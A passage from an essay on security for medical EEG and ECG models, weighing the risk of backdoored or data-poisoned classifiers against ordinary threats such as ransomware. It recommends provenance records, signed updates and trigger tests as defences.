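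The harm from an attack on a consumer EEG headset depends on how people use it. A false meditation score matters little, but someone might use the same headset to control a wheelchair or watch for seizures, even if the maker sells it only for relaxation. That person would have no assurance that anyone had tested the classifier for that use, let alone checked it for a backdoor. Radio attacks are also a concern, since those described in *Brain-Hack* took over three devices, including a consumer headset.

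A medical device developer who needs a lot of EEG might add recordings from consumer headset users to a pre-training set, and anyone with an account could then contribute poisoned data. No such case seems to be known. If one occurred, provenance records would at least show which medical models had used the data.

### Should ordinary security come first?

There is a strong case for dealing with ordinary security failures before backdoors. Nobody has documented a backdoor attack on an EEG or ECG model outside research, but criminals already attack hospitals. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes medical devices and healthcare as a favourite target. The FDA notes that the WannaCry ransomware affected hospital systems and devices around the world, and that a ransomware attack on a German hospital in 2020 forced patients to go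 elsewhere.

Ransomware makes files or whole systems unusable until the victim pays. Bagley and colleagues cite over 4,700 confirmed attacks across all industries between January and September 2025, nearly 50% more than a year earlier. Such an attack can make every ECG in a hospital unavailable at once, whereas a backdoor attacker needs access to both the model's training and a particular recording. A hospital with money for only one project would do better to secure its network and keep working backups than to search its ECG software for triggers.

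Measures that protect medical devices against ordinary cyberattacks often help against backdoors too. Access controls make it harder for criminals to install ransomware and for anyone to alter training data. Signed updates keep out both ordinary malware and backdoored models. A developer that already does these things well would need to add only a few measures for backdoors, such as records of where data came from and a test for triggers.

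Timing is another reason not to put off dealing with backdoors. A hospital can install a security patch after a device goes on sale, but a developer that didn't record which copy of a public model it used may be unable to find out five years later, when someone reports that one copy contained a backdoor. Keeping that record takes almost no effort at the time.

The lack of known backdoor attacks is also weaker evidence that none have occurred than it would be for ransomware. Ransomware attackers announce themselves because they want payment, whereas a backdoor attack could be mistaken for an ordinary error. But this doesn't make backdoor attacks likely, and it can't justify a large programme of its own, because the same argument would apply to any undetectable threat.

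Hospitals and developers should budget for backdoors differently. A hospital usually has no access to a device's training data or the model's weights, so it can do little about a backdoor beyond asking the maker about provenance, trigger tests and updates. It should spend nearly all of its security budget on ordinary security. A developer that builds diagnostic models on public data can check the training data more easily than any later user, so file hashes, a sample of re-read labels and a five-hour pulse test are reasonable precautions even if an attack is unlikely.
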